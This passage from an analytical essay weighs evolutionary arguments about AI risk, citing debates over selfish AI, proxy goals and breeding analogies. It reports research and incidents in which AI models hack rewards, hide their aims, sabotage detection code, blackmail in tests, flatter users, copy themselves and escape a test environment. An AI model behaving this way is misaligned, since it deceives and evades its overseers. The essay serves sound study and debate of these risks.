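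A sufficiently intelligent system might also work out what its developers are looking for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich respond that such a system would already have to be selfish, so deception can't explain how selfishness evolved. For natural selection to be the cause, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the developers noticing and selecting against the change. They do not claim to rule out deceptive systems that arise in other ways, such as through training.

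Boudry and Friederich do accept Hendrycks's conclusion in one situation. They would expect AI systems to evolve drives for dominance and self-preservation if the systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations. They compare this to domestic animals, which "go feral" when they escape and begin to breed freely. They add that very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. That would make Hendrycks's prediction less certain, but it wouldn't make the systems safe, because they would choose their successors by their own criteria rather than ours.

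### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published the article *Evolvable AI*, which draws a similar distinction. According to Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), they contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for selection and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They warn that evolving AI could be dangerous long before it matched human intelligence; viruses are dangerous even though they have no intelligence.

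Unlike Boudry and Friederich, they think the breeder scenario could lead to a loss of control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where one of them works, explains that farmers have selected animals for traits that do not affect how easily people can control them. A cow that gives more milk is no harder to fence in. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and a more capable system may be harder to control.

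This would be an example of traits that change together, like the beaks and legs of the imaginary birds. We can use the same equation, Δz̄ = **G**β, to see what it would take. Let capability and controllability each have a variance of 1, and let their covariance be −0.8, so that more capable systems tend to be less controllable. Developers select for capability with a strength of 1 and for controllability with a strength of 0.5:

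- **Capability:** (1 × 1) + (−0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6
- **Controllability:** (−0.8 × 1) + (1 × 0.5) = −0.3

Controllability falls even though the developers want more of it. To stop it from falling, they would have to select for controllability at least 0.8 times as strongly as they select for capability. If the covariance between the two traits were positive, selecting for capability would make the systems easier to control.

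The risk in the breeder scenario therefore depends on a relationship that nobody in this debate has measured. It could also change, because engineers can look for designs that are both capable and controllable, whereas a breeder must work with the available animals. Still, selection in animal breeding can have unplanned effects. When researchers bred foxes for tameness, the animals' appearance changed too.

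Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose centralised human control over the reproduction of evolvable AI, including a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They argue that regulation is needed to avoid a harmful arms race while keeping the benefits of powerful AI, according to the part of their article's summary reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*.

### Boudry's reply and the authors' answer

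Boudry replied in July 2026 with a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thought that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close it was. They defended their position in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), and Boudry continued the exchange in an essay.

One disagreement is about testing. Müller and colleagues argue that developers will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, because nobody can fully understand their inner workings. They also argue that behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this is somewhat risky, but points out that dog breeders also judged animals by visible traits for thousands of years.

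The comparison with dogs leaves out an important difference in scale, which is that a company can run millions of copies of the same flawed model, while a dangerous dog that gets past its breeder is only one animal. Suppose a model fails disastrously in one task out of a million. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. If customers then use copies of that model for a billion tasks, we should expect about 1,000 failures.

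They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think that AI systems could use deception to gain leverage over people, and eventually to reproduce with heritable variation. Boudry replies that only the appearance of deception has emerged so far. A moth with false eyes on its wings benefits from deceiving birds, because moths with the pattern leave more descendants. But he argues that a language model's future does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

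That is not always true. If misleading answers get higher ratings during training, training will make them more common, and if customers prefer a misleading assistant, its developer has a reason to base the next version on it. But Boudry is right that neither process necessarily favours a system that deceives people in order to survive. We can therefore have good reason to predict misleading answers without good reason to predict a drive for self-preservation.

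Finally, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that excessive caution can also do harm, as he thinks it did with nuclear power and genetically modified crops. This part of the dispute is about how to act on an uncertain forecast, not whether it is right. In practice the two sides are closer than their arguments suggest, because Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

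### Who controls reproduction now?

Developers decide which AI models to train, release and withdraw. As Boudry and Friederich put it, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, many more people control it, and withdrawing every copy becomes much harder. But people still choose which copies to run and modify, so even these models don't yet form an ecosystem in Müller and colleagues' sense.

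Some AI systems, however, can already copy themselves. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint as evidence that systems have done so without explicit instructions, and a 2026 preprint in which systems exploited security weaknesses to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve through natural selection but argue that such abilities could make the ecosystem scenario possible.

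Readers of Boudry's essay also raised an incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One reader described it as self-preservation and replication. The agents exceeded the limits that people had set, but to be feral in the biological sense, they would have to make copies that keep copying themselves without human control.

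A population of copies can persist only if each copy leaves at least one successor on average before someone deletes it. Suppose each copy tries to reproduce twice. If 40% of attempts succeed, each copy leaves 0.8 successors on average, and 1,000 copies will dwindle to about 110 after ten generations. If 60% succeed, each leaves 1.2, and 1,000 copies will grow to about 6,200. A moderate improvement in the systems, or a moderate weakening of security, could therefore allow a population to spread when it would otherwise die out.

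A population of AI systems can spread without evolving, because computers can make exact copies and selection can only act on heritable differences. The systems might create such differences by rewriting their own instructions. Boudry and Friederich point out that Hendrycks doesn't say whether variation would come mainly from copying errors or from deliberate changes.

Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need measurable criteria for deciding when an AI system can evolve. They propose assessing the whole system in which a model operates, not only the model itself. Without such criteria, it would be hard to tell when a breeder scenario was turning into an ecosystem.

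### Could humans and AI evolve as a unit?

The biologist Paul Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes a possibility that doesn't fit neatly into either scenario. Several times in the history of life, entities that had once reproduced separately have become parts of a larger individual. The ancestors of mitochondria, for example, were free-living bacteria. They now supply energy inside our cells and have lost most of their genes. Rainey asks whether humans and AI could combine in a similar way, and considers three routes:

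- AI systems that do not reproduce could become so important to society that they change which people, or groups of people, leave more descendants.
- AI systems that do reproduce could form partnerships with humans, as separate species sometimes do.
- Parents could pass AI systems on to their children, so that each child inherited a combination of genes and software.

To become a new kind of individual, a combination of human and AI would have to reproduce and pass on its traits, and only the second and third routes could allow that. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Rainey called some such transitions "imminently realizable". He argued that the third route requires only a rule that gives each child a device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. But natural selection on families would be slow, because human generations last decades.

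Businesses might change faster. They compete but don't normally have offspring. Rainey suggests that if a company's knowledge and routines became part of an AI system, someone could copy the system, recruit new staff and create a second company much like the first. Competition might then favour the combinations of business and AI that were best at reproducing, and those businesses would tend to hire and keep people who followed the system's decisions.

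In this case people could approve every copy and still lose influence over what they were selecting. Managers might copy the most profitable combination each time, even if it gave employees less freedom than the last one. Rainey notes that in every known transition the parts of the new individual have lost much of their independence, and that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the original partner will stay in charge. He calls his analysis speculative. He identifies conditions under which selection could act on humans and AI together, but does not estimate how likely those conditions are.

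### Which predictions are well founded?

AI development meets some of the conditions for a predictable response to selection, because there are many versions to choose from and competition between them is strong. We can therefore be fairly confident that AI systems will get better at whatever developers measure and customers pay for. This forecast covers what the systems will do but not how they will do it, like the forecast that bacteria will somehow survive an antibiotic.

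When users can't easily check results, we can also reasonably expect some systems to succeed by seeming better than they are. The prediction is weaker for tasks with clear tests, because a program that fails to run is harder to pass off as a success than bad investment advice. Developers can also select against misleading answers once they can detect them.

We can predict fairly safely that systems will stay in use longer if they are hard to replace, but this doesn't imply that they will want to survive. The QWERTY keyboard has outlasted its rivals without any drive for self-preservation. So evidence that companies find an AI system hard to give up is not evidence that it would resist being switched off.

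Hendrycks's prediction of selfish AI is well founded only if AI systems reproduce without effective human control, pass on their differences, and compete for long enough. We could then expect them to become harder to remove, for much the same reason that we expect bacteria to become resistant to antibiotics. But we could not predict how they would resist removal or how much harm they would do. Boudry notes that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and that viruses often become less deadly, though neither tendency guarantees human safety.

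We cannot yet predict precisely what AI systems will become. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI systems inherit probabilities of acting in line with human interests or on their own behalf. The paper acknowledges that important quantities in the model are hard to estimate and that human organisations may affect which systems spread.

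Those organisations can also change the selection pressure in response to a forecast. Developers who take Hendrycks's prediction seriously can stop rewarding the traits he describes, and governments can penalise companies that continue to reward them. Whether enough of them will do so while competing with each other depends on politics and economics, and we can't predict it from evolutionary theory.

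## Does human evolution show that trained AI systems will have unpredictable goals?

Some writers use evolution to predict what will happen inside a single AI system during training, before it competes with any other. In "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that training will give advanced AI systems strange goals that nobody intended. Their main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet people love ice cream, which doesn't increase their fertility, and use contraception, which reduces it.

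Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train them mostly by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces a measured error. Yudkowsky and Soares think a system could score well on whatever the developers measure and still pursue something else. They expect a powerful enough system to kill everyone as a side effect.

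Before the book, Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out the idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They considered a training process that produces a system with a goal of its own. That goal could differ from what training rewards, even if the system scored well throughout training. Their example was natural selection, which produced humans with goals other than genetic fitness. Much earlier, in *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky had asked why evolution did not simply give us the concept of genetic fitness. An animal that wanted only to pass on its genes would stop eating fatty food once it learned that doing so no longer helped.

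### From hoarding nuts to eating ice cream

The argument has three steps:

1. Training produces systems that pursue proxies, which are things that went along with success during training.
2. In new conditions, pursuing the proxies no longer leads to success.
3. Nobody can know beforehand which proxies a system will acquire or how it will pursue them.

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, one of the book's online supplements, Yudkowsky and Soares use squirrels to explain why proxies arise. Storing nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and have young in the spring would take a sophisticated brain, and squirrels had to survive winters long before they could have evolved one. An instinct to hide nuts was much easier for mutation to produce. The instinct is crude, and the few studies available suggest that squirrels leave at least 70% of the nuts they hide unrecovered. Beavers have a similarly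 crude instinct to plug holes where they hear running water, and they ignore visible leaks that engineers have silenced.

Our liking for sweet food is a proxy of the same kind. It led our ancestors to nutritious food, but it now leads people to eat sweets that make them ill.

AI systems can make similar mistakes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program to play a video game in which it had to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. Placing the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made this mistake much rarer. The experiment supports the first two steps of the argument, but it also shows that a developer who suspects a particular proxy can train against it.

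Contraception is a less clear example than it looks. Many people who use it also want children, and people limited family size by other means, including infanticide, long before modern contraceptives. The gap between what evolution selected for and what people want also depends on how we describe the selection. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional debate by Zack Davis between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, points out that we say farmers breed cows for milk, not for fitness. By the same standard, evolution selected our ancestors for finding mates, gathering food, making allies and avoiding disease. People still care about all of these, so the gap looks much smaller.

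Ice cream is supposed to illustrate the third step. In the book, hypothetical aliens study our ancestors' need for energy and salt, and guess that modern humans will love bear fat with honey and salt flakes. In *I ate bear fat with honey and salt flakes*, a reader describes serving this dish to six people, who also rated ice cream. Both foods averaged 8.5 out of 10. Three people preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat, and one gave both full marks.

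Six volunteers who knew about the book are not a representative sample. Other readers also replied that shops still sell ice cream and not bear fat. One reader thought the aliens could have foreseen this too, because cows are easier to farm than bears and sugar is easier to produce in bulk than honey. Such explanations are much easier to find in hindsight. But aliens who knew that our ancestors liked sweet and fatty food could reasonably have predicted that we would make a lot of it. As with bacteria and antibiotics, the general outcome was easier to predict than the details.

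Yudkowsky and Soares write that an advanced system's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". These are separate claims, because an outcome can be unpredictable and still acceptable, as when a child chooses a flavour of ice cream. Unpredictable goals are dangerous only if most of the goals that training might produce are unacceptable.

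The pessimist in Davis's dialogue argues that if a future that humans survive requires 100 bits of exact specification, a goal chosen at random has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰, of meeting it. The optimist replies that an approximation might be enough. Training also does not choose goals at random, so the chance of a good enough goal depends on how strongly training favours the goals developers want. Human evolution can help us estimate that only if natural selection works enough like gradient descent.

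### What each process adjusts

Gradient descent changes each parameter, *θ*, according to a simple rule:

**new θ = θ − η × (dE/dθ)**

*E* is the measured error, and d*E*/d*θ* is the slope, the rate at which the error rises as the parameter rises. The developers choose *η*, which controls the size of the steps. If the slope is 4 and *η* is 0.01, the parameter falls by 0.04. A computer works out the slopes for all the parameters together, adjusts every parameter, and repeats with new data.

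Natural selection has no such guide, because mutations arise at random. Llama 3.1, a language model released by Meta in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Estimating all their slopes by changing one parameter at a time would take about 405 billion tests.

The two processes also differ in how much information they can store. Yudkowsky and Soares give figures in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Llama's parameters take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, over a thousand times as much.

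Natural selection also adds information slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares put the rate at a handful of bits per generation. As a rough illustration, if one in eight offspring survives to breed and genes alone determine which one, selection supplies log₂(8) = 3 bits. Gradient descent can take in far more from a single batch of text.

| Process | What it adjusts | What guides each change | Who can correct it |
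|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | A genome, which then shapes how a brain grows and learns | Number of descendants | Nobody |
| Animal breeding | A genome | The breeder's choice of parents | The breeder, who sees bodies and behaviour |
| Gradient descent | Every parameter of a network | The slope of a measured error | Developers, who can change the data and the target and partly inspect the network |
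| Learning in a lifetime | Connections in a brain | Rewards and failed predictions | Parents and teachers, who see behaviour |

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) concludes from these differences that trained systems should be much more predictable than evolved animals. A genome contains none of what an animal learns during its life, so natural selection has only loose control over what the animal will want. But gradient descent directly adjusts the network that produces a trained system's behaviour.

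Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference but think it makes kindness less likely. A genome is too small to hold a full guide to when lying is useful. Our ancestors also had to seem trustworthy before they were clever enough to work out when they could lie safely. Genes that made them real friends were a simple way to make them seem like good friends. A system trained by gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it could talk like a friend without being one. They would not even expect a second run of evolution, starting from something like a jellyfish, to produce the same values.

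Both sides could be right, because training can closely control a system's behaviour without closely controlling the reasons for it. But this reply weakens the original argument, because if human friendship depended on a feature of evolution that gradient descent lacks, our love of ice cream might have too. We can't assume that only the bad results will carry over to AI.

Networks tend somewhat towards simple solutions, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. The optimist in Davis's dialogue mentions a network that researchers trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock (9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial). The researchers examined its inner workings and found that it had learned a general method for such sums. The simple solution was the one they wanted in that case, but it is less obvious whether being helpful is simpler than seeming helpful.

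Developers can sometimes predict which behaviour training will favour by checking the ratings used in training, without knowing anything about human evolution. Suppose people rate answers to 1,000 questions, and an honest system and a flattering one would give the same answer to 950 of them. If the raters prefer the flattering answer to 30 of the other 50, the flattering system wins approval 980 times and the honest one 970 times, so training slightly favours flattery. If better-informed raters preferred the honest answer to 45 of those 50, the honest system would win by 995 to 955.

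In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that real AI systems have learned to seek users' approval rather than what is good for them, "just as theory has predicted for decades". This is evidence that training can produce proxy goals. But if theory predicted this goal, it is a poor example of an unpredictable one.

### Did evolution train modern humans?

Another objection, from the AI researcher Quintin Pope, is that evolution shaped how people learn, not the values they learn within their lifetimes. He makes this argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), mainly to answer the prediction that AI systems' abilities will suddenly leap ahead, as humanity's did, but it also affects the argument about goals.

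Pope estimates that culture accumulates information roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. If a brain makes two small adjustments per second, it makes about 1.26 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution changes the population's mix of genes once. When a person dies, almost everything their brain has learned is lost except what culture preserves. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000, the equivalent of about 126,000 adjustments would remain. The estimate assumes that one adjustment to a brain carries at least as much information as one generation of selection.

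Pope describes ancestral and modern humans as separate "training runs", in which similar brains learned from different experiences. Yudkowsky and Soares instead treat a modern person as a system that was trained in one environment and now operates in another. But someone who likes ice cream did not grow up on the savannah. A modern child tastes ice cream, enjoys it, and learns to want more.

The summary of Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* adds that evolution could not have discouraged a taste for ice cream, because our ancestors had no ice cream, whereas AI developers can penalise unwanted behaviour. For AI training to fail as evolution did, Pope argues, a developer would have to build one learning system inside another, leave human aims out of the inner system's rewards, give it billions of times more computation than the outer system, and then never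 intervene.

This objection shows that a person eating ice cream is not like a trained network meeting unfamiliar data. But the pleasure we take in sugar is still an inherited proxy. Evolution gave us rewards that worked well enough at the time, and later conditions exposed their faults. Developers who reward an AI system for pleasing its users may make a similar mistake. On this reading, the human case illustrates the danger of badly chosen rewards, but is little evidence about whether training on well-chosen ones would go wrong.

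Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely only on the parallel with evolution. They expect any method of growing a very intelligent system to run into complications, including some that have no equivalent in biology. Pope's objection would then not defeat their conclusion, but they would need evidence about those complications from outside evolution. Pope himself accepts that if AI systems repeatedly choose or rewrite their own training data, feedback could move them away from human values, though he thinks the risk is manageable.

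Pope thinks human learning is a better comparison than evolution, and so do Barnett and colleagues. They give the example of a child in a culture where everyone considers it wrong to lend money at interest, who will very probably grow up to agree. But children also reject much of what adults teach them, so even on this comparison, values are less predictable than the example suggests.

Buckman takes the opposite view in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. People learn throughout their lives, whereas a network is usually trained before anyone uses it, on the text of the whole internet. Gradient descent is like human learning in what it adjusts and like natural selection in when it stops, so neither comparison can replace experiments on networks.

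### Is the claim testable?

Barnett and his co-authors, who founded the AI company Mechanize, make the more basic objection that no observation could disprove Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations unlike anything in the training data, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly conversation is weak evidence about a system's goals, because developers trained the system to sound friendly.

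Barnett and colleagues reply that one could explain away any good behaviour this way. A coworker who brings homemade biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but we would be foolish to think so without specific evidence.

The comparison with the colleague's biscuits is not quite fair, because nobody selected the colleague from thousands of candidates for seeming generous. A friendly answer is also only weak evidence that a system wants to help. Suppose we think a system is equally likely to want to help or to be merely playing a helpful role. If the first kind of system would give a friendly answer 99% of the time and the second 95%, one friendly answer lowers the probability that the system is playing a role from 50% to 49%. More such answers may add little, because a system that can play the role in one ordinary conversation can play it in the next.

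Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right to discount this evidence, but because it fits both theories, it can't support theirs either. They also give examples of bad behaviour, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks or flattered users excessively. Barnett and colleagues point out that humans do all of these things. The examples show that training can go wrong, but not that AI systems have the alien goals Yudkowsky and Soares predict.

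One reader of the essay objected that an argument can be sound before anyone can test it, since some dangers might appear only in very capable systems. That is true, but such an argument needs strong premises, and we have seen that natural selection differs from gradient descent in several important ways. We can already test parts of the claim, too, such as whether training on one thing changes behaviour elsewhere and whether researchers can predict the change.

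### Would breeding be a closer comparison?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano, like Boudry and Friederich, prefers a comparison with breeding, because developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would quite likely stay that way across the present range of human behaviour. He adds that if the cleverest of these friendly humans carefully ran the breeding programme, it might not break down until their descendants were far more capable than we are.

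Christiano calls this a much more tentative conclusion, and he thinks AI could well end in catastrophe. The pessimist in Davis's dialogue mentions breeding experiments that went wrong. In one, researchers selected insects for small populations, expecting them to have fewer young, but the insects evolved to eat each other's larvae. In another, breeders chose the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop and got aggressive birds that made their neighbours less productive.

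In both cases, the animals evolved what the breeders had selected for, which was not what the breeders wanted. A hen that bullies its neighbours lays more eggs than they do. The optimist argues that a breeder who had thought about this might have predicted the result, and breeders can also change the criterion. The geneticist William Muir later selected whole cages of hens by their combined output and got birds that were more productive and less violent.

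Defenders of the evolutionary argument reply that people can only select for what they observe. Tigers are bright orange, but their prey have trouble telling orange from green, so natural selection did not remove the colour. An AI system might have an equally conspicuous trait that its developers' tests can't detect. Breeders also start with an animal whose instincts they know fairly well, whereas a network starts with random parameters.

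Gradient descent also has advantages over breeding. Developers can train a network on billions of examples of what they want, and it can learn to write fluent English, which nobody could breed a dog to do.

### The Siberian foxes

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began the best-known test of breeding for friendliness, using silver foxes from fur farms and selecting them for tameness. His colleague Lyudmila Trut described the method and results in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). The researchers tested each cub's reaction to people every month by offering it food and trying to stroke it. They usually let no more than about 5% of the males and 20% of the females breed. To make sure any change was inherited, they limited the foxes' contact with people and did not train them.

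Some foxes soon began to wag their tails and whine for attention. The researchers classed the friendliest as the "domesticated elite", which made up 18% of cubs by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70 to 80% by the late 1990s. This is what the breeder's equation predicts for a heritable trait under strong, steady selection.

Belyaev had also predicted that selecting for tameness alone would produce other features common in domestic animals. From about the eighth generation, the team reported foxes with white patches, floppy ears and curled tails. Many writers have since cited these changes as proof that selecting for one trait can transform others, as it did the imaginary birds' beaks and legs.

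That part of the story is now in doubt. In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019), Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced the foxes' ancestry to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. Photographs from the 1920s show tame Canadian foxes with white patches, so such traits existed before Belyaev began. They could have become more common because he started with a limited number of foxes and inbreeding exposed rare variants. Trut and colleagues rejected this criticism in 2020, arguing that the Siberian foxes had changed in ways the Canadian ones had not.

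The foxes are good evidence that selection can make a population friendlier, but poor evidence about side effects. Testing them was also simpler than testing an AI system would be. A fox that let a stranger stroke it was tame in the sense the researchers cared about, and it could not know that its chance to breed depended on the result. An AI system might behave well because it has worked out that it is being tested.

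### What happens when researchers train networks

Evidence from neural networks themselves bears more directly on the question. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues took GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and receives code with hidden security flaws. The examples did not mention ethics or AI.

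The model learned to write insecure code, as the researchers intended. It also began to praise Nazi leaders, give dangerous advice and say that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to eight questions the team had selected were of this kind, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 6% on a larger set of questions the team had fixed in advance.

Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising.

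In a further experiment, the user in the examples said that the insecure code was for a class on computer security, and the model learned to write the same code without becoming hostile in general. The model's general behaviour seems to have depended less on the code itself than on the kind of character who would have written it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, supported this explanation by identifying a pattern of activity inside the network that is linked to morally dubious characters and grew stronger in the misaligned models. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour.

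These researchers had chosen harmful training data. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, examines reward hacking, which could happen by accident. In reward hacking, a system finds a way to score well without doing the task. For example, a program can stop a test early in a way that makes the computer record a pass. The team gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on real programming tasks that it could cheat on.

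As expected, the model learned to cheat. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses included private reasoning about hiding its real aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

Betley's experiment with the security class suggested a remedy, which Anthropic's team tested by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable because it would help the team understand the tasks. The model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. By November, researchers were making successful predictions from a finding that had surprised them in February, although nobody could fully explain why it occurred. Biologists similarly rely on repeatability when they predict the colour of a sixth population of fish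 from the first five.

These results support Yudkowsky and Soares's view that training on one thing can change a system in ways its developers did not intend. They give less support to the claim that the resulting goals will be alien, because the models behaved like villains from human stories. This suggests that the text they had learned from strongly influenced how they changed. The researchers did not need human evolution to explain or correct the change.

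### Could developers find the faults in time?

Developers can correct a fault in an earlier system after finding it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this will become impossible once a system is powerful enough to defeat every attempt to change it. Methods that developers could test only on weaker systems would then have to work the first time.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be such a sharp division. They expect AI systems to spend time in a position like Microsoft's, hard to shut down but unable to take over the world, when people could still notice problems and respond. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that the first attempt at the critical point must succeed, but he thinks we can learn from earlier failures. He also expects developers to keep training systems as the systems gradually become more intelligent, so no method would have to keep working across one enormous jump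 in intelligence.

Anthropic's experiment shows how such correction can appear to work when it hasn't. The team gave the cheating model ordinary safety training, based on conversations. The model then behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved on longer tasks it did by itself. The team found the failure because they had also tested the model on those tasks. More varied safety training reduced the problem.

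Developers cannot safely test how a system would behave if it had a real opportunity to take control permanently. They can simulate one, but a system intelligent enough to use the opportunity might recognise the simulation. If gradual training keeps producing the same behaviour in each new situation, that is some reason to expect it in the next one. The strength of that reason depends on how different the next situation is, which we can't learn from our ancestors' move from foraging to supermarkets.

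## Does unpredictability mean that long-run futures will diverge?

Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution to argue that nobody can foresee what a trained AI system will want. A similar argument covers the whole future of technology:

1. We can often foresee which traits selection will favour.
2. We usually can't foresee what will evolve as a result.
3. The development of machines resembles evolution.
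4. Future machines will therefore differ widely from one another and from what people want.

Good evidence supports the second premise for fine details or long periods, and the third is partly true. But together the premises show at most that we can't predict the outcome. To reach the conclusion, we also need to know that small differences would change the outcome, that the possible outcomes differ in ways that matter, and that most of them are bad.

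### Four claims that need different evidence

An outcome is unpredictable if we don't have enough information to forecast it. We can support a claim that an outcome is unpredictable with a record of failed forecasts, or by showing that forecasters can't get the information they need. However, an unpredictable outcome may still be the only possible one. Someone who had never studied the enzyme in Weinreich's experiment couldn't have named the combination of mutations that gives the most resistance to cefotaxime, yet every sequence of mutations in which each step increases resistance leads to it.

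To show that small differences change the outcome, we have to compare histories that start almost alike. Small differences can change the outcome in chaotic systems, and also in Arthur's model of competing technologies, where the order in which buyers arrive can decide the winner. Such systems can still be predictable to someone with the right information. For example, a signaller who moves railway points by a few centimetres can send a train to a different city and know which city it will reach.

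Whether outcomes differ in ways that matter depends on what we care about. The width of a country's railway track may be the result of an early accident, but most passengers never notice it. Which country built the first atomic bomb mattered much more. Evidence that designs would vary if history were rerun doesn't show whether the things we care about would vary too.

The claim that most outcomes are bad depends on a standard of value and an estimate of how likely each outcome is. Suppose there are 1,000 possible outcomes, 990 bad and 10 good. If all are equally likely, there is a 99% chance of a bad one. But if each good outcome is 1,000 times as likely as each bad one, the chance of a good one is 10,000/(10,000 + 990), or about 91%. Differences in likelihood this large are possible, as the RNA simulations showed, though they could just as easily favour a few of the bad outcomes. We can't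 infer from unpredictability alone whether a good or a bad outcome is more likely.

### Measuring the uncertainty

Entropy, a measure from information theory, helps to show how the first three claims come apart. If outcome *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy is:

**H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ**

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose that several populations evolve under the same pressure, and that each could reach any of twelve genotypes with equal probability. Our uncertainty about which genotype a particular population will reach is log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. If all twelve genotypes perform the same function, our uncertainty about the function is zero.

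There can also be levels in between. In this imaginary case, each of four genes is involved in three of the genotypes, and one genotype lets the bacteria use a new food:

| What we want to know | Possible answers | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The exact genotype | Twelve, equally likely | 3.6 bits |
| Which gene changed | Four, equally likely | 2 bits |
| Whether the population can use the new food | Yes for one genotype, no for eleven | 0.4 bits |
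| Whether it can live on its usual food | Yes for all twelve | 0 bits |

Grouping outcomes this way can reduce uncertainty but never increase it, because anyone who knew the genotype would also know the answers to the other questions.

We could also have 3.6 bits of uncertainty without any divergence. Suppose all twelve populations will reach the same genotype, but we have no idea which of twelve possible genotypes it will be. Before the experiment, we are as uncertain about each population as we were when their outcomes could differ. But once we see one population's outcome, we have no uncertainty about the next, whereas we would still have 3.6 bits if the outcomes were independent.

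Technology has only one history, so we can't run this test on it as a whole. We couldn't tell from a long record of failed technology forecasts whether history could have gone many ways, or only one way that nobody knew enough to predict.

Entropy also tells us nothing about whether an outcome is good. If every population were certain to die out, the entropy would be zero.

### Would our own descendants be just as dangerous?

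In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument proves too much. In his summary, they argue that we can't predict what powerful AI systems will want, and that most of the things such systems could want would lead them to kill us.

Hanson points out that this reasoning isn't specific to AI, because selection and culture will change our descendants too. Suppose we divide all future creatures into a small group that includes us and a much larger, more powerful group. If we can't predict what the larger group will want, the same reasoning implies that its members will kill us. We would then have to prevent any such group from existing, even if its members were our great-great-grandchildren.

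Some people told Hanson that AI is different because it may change faster than our descendants, or because its desires are easier to reshape. He replies that culture can change human values fairly quickly and makes people's desires quite flexible. He also doubts that the speed of change should be measured by the clock rather than relative to how fast the creatures involved experience events.

A better reply, from a comment on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, is that people who value joy can deliberately create others who value it. The commenter compares this to designing engines. Most ways of putting iron together don't produce a working engine, and random changes to an engine's blueprint would ruin it, but an engineer who understands the design may be able to improve it.

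This answers Hanson's objection for changes that people understand and choose. It also changes the argument, because the danger now comes from a lack of control, not from unpredictability alone. The engineers who built the first petrol engines could not have predicted the engines of a century later, but those engines worked because engineers had tested each improvement. Whether the comparison applies to AI depends on whether developers are more like engineers or more like people making random changes. Gradient descent is far from random, but its users understand the results much less well than engineers understand engines.

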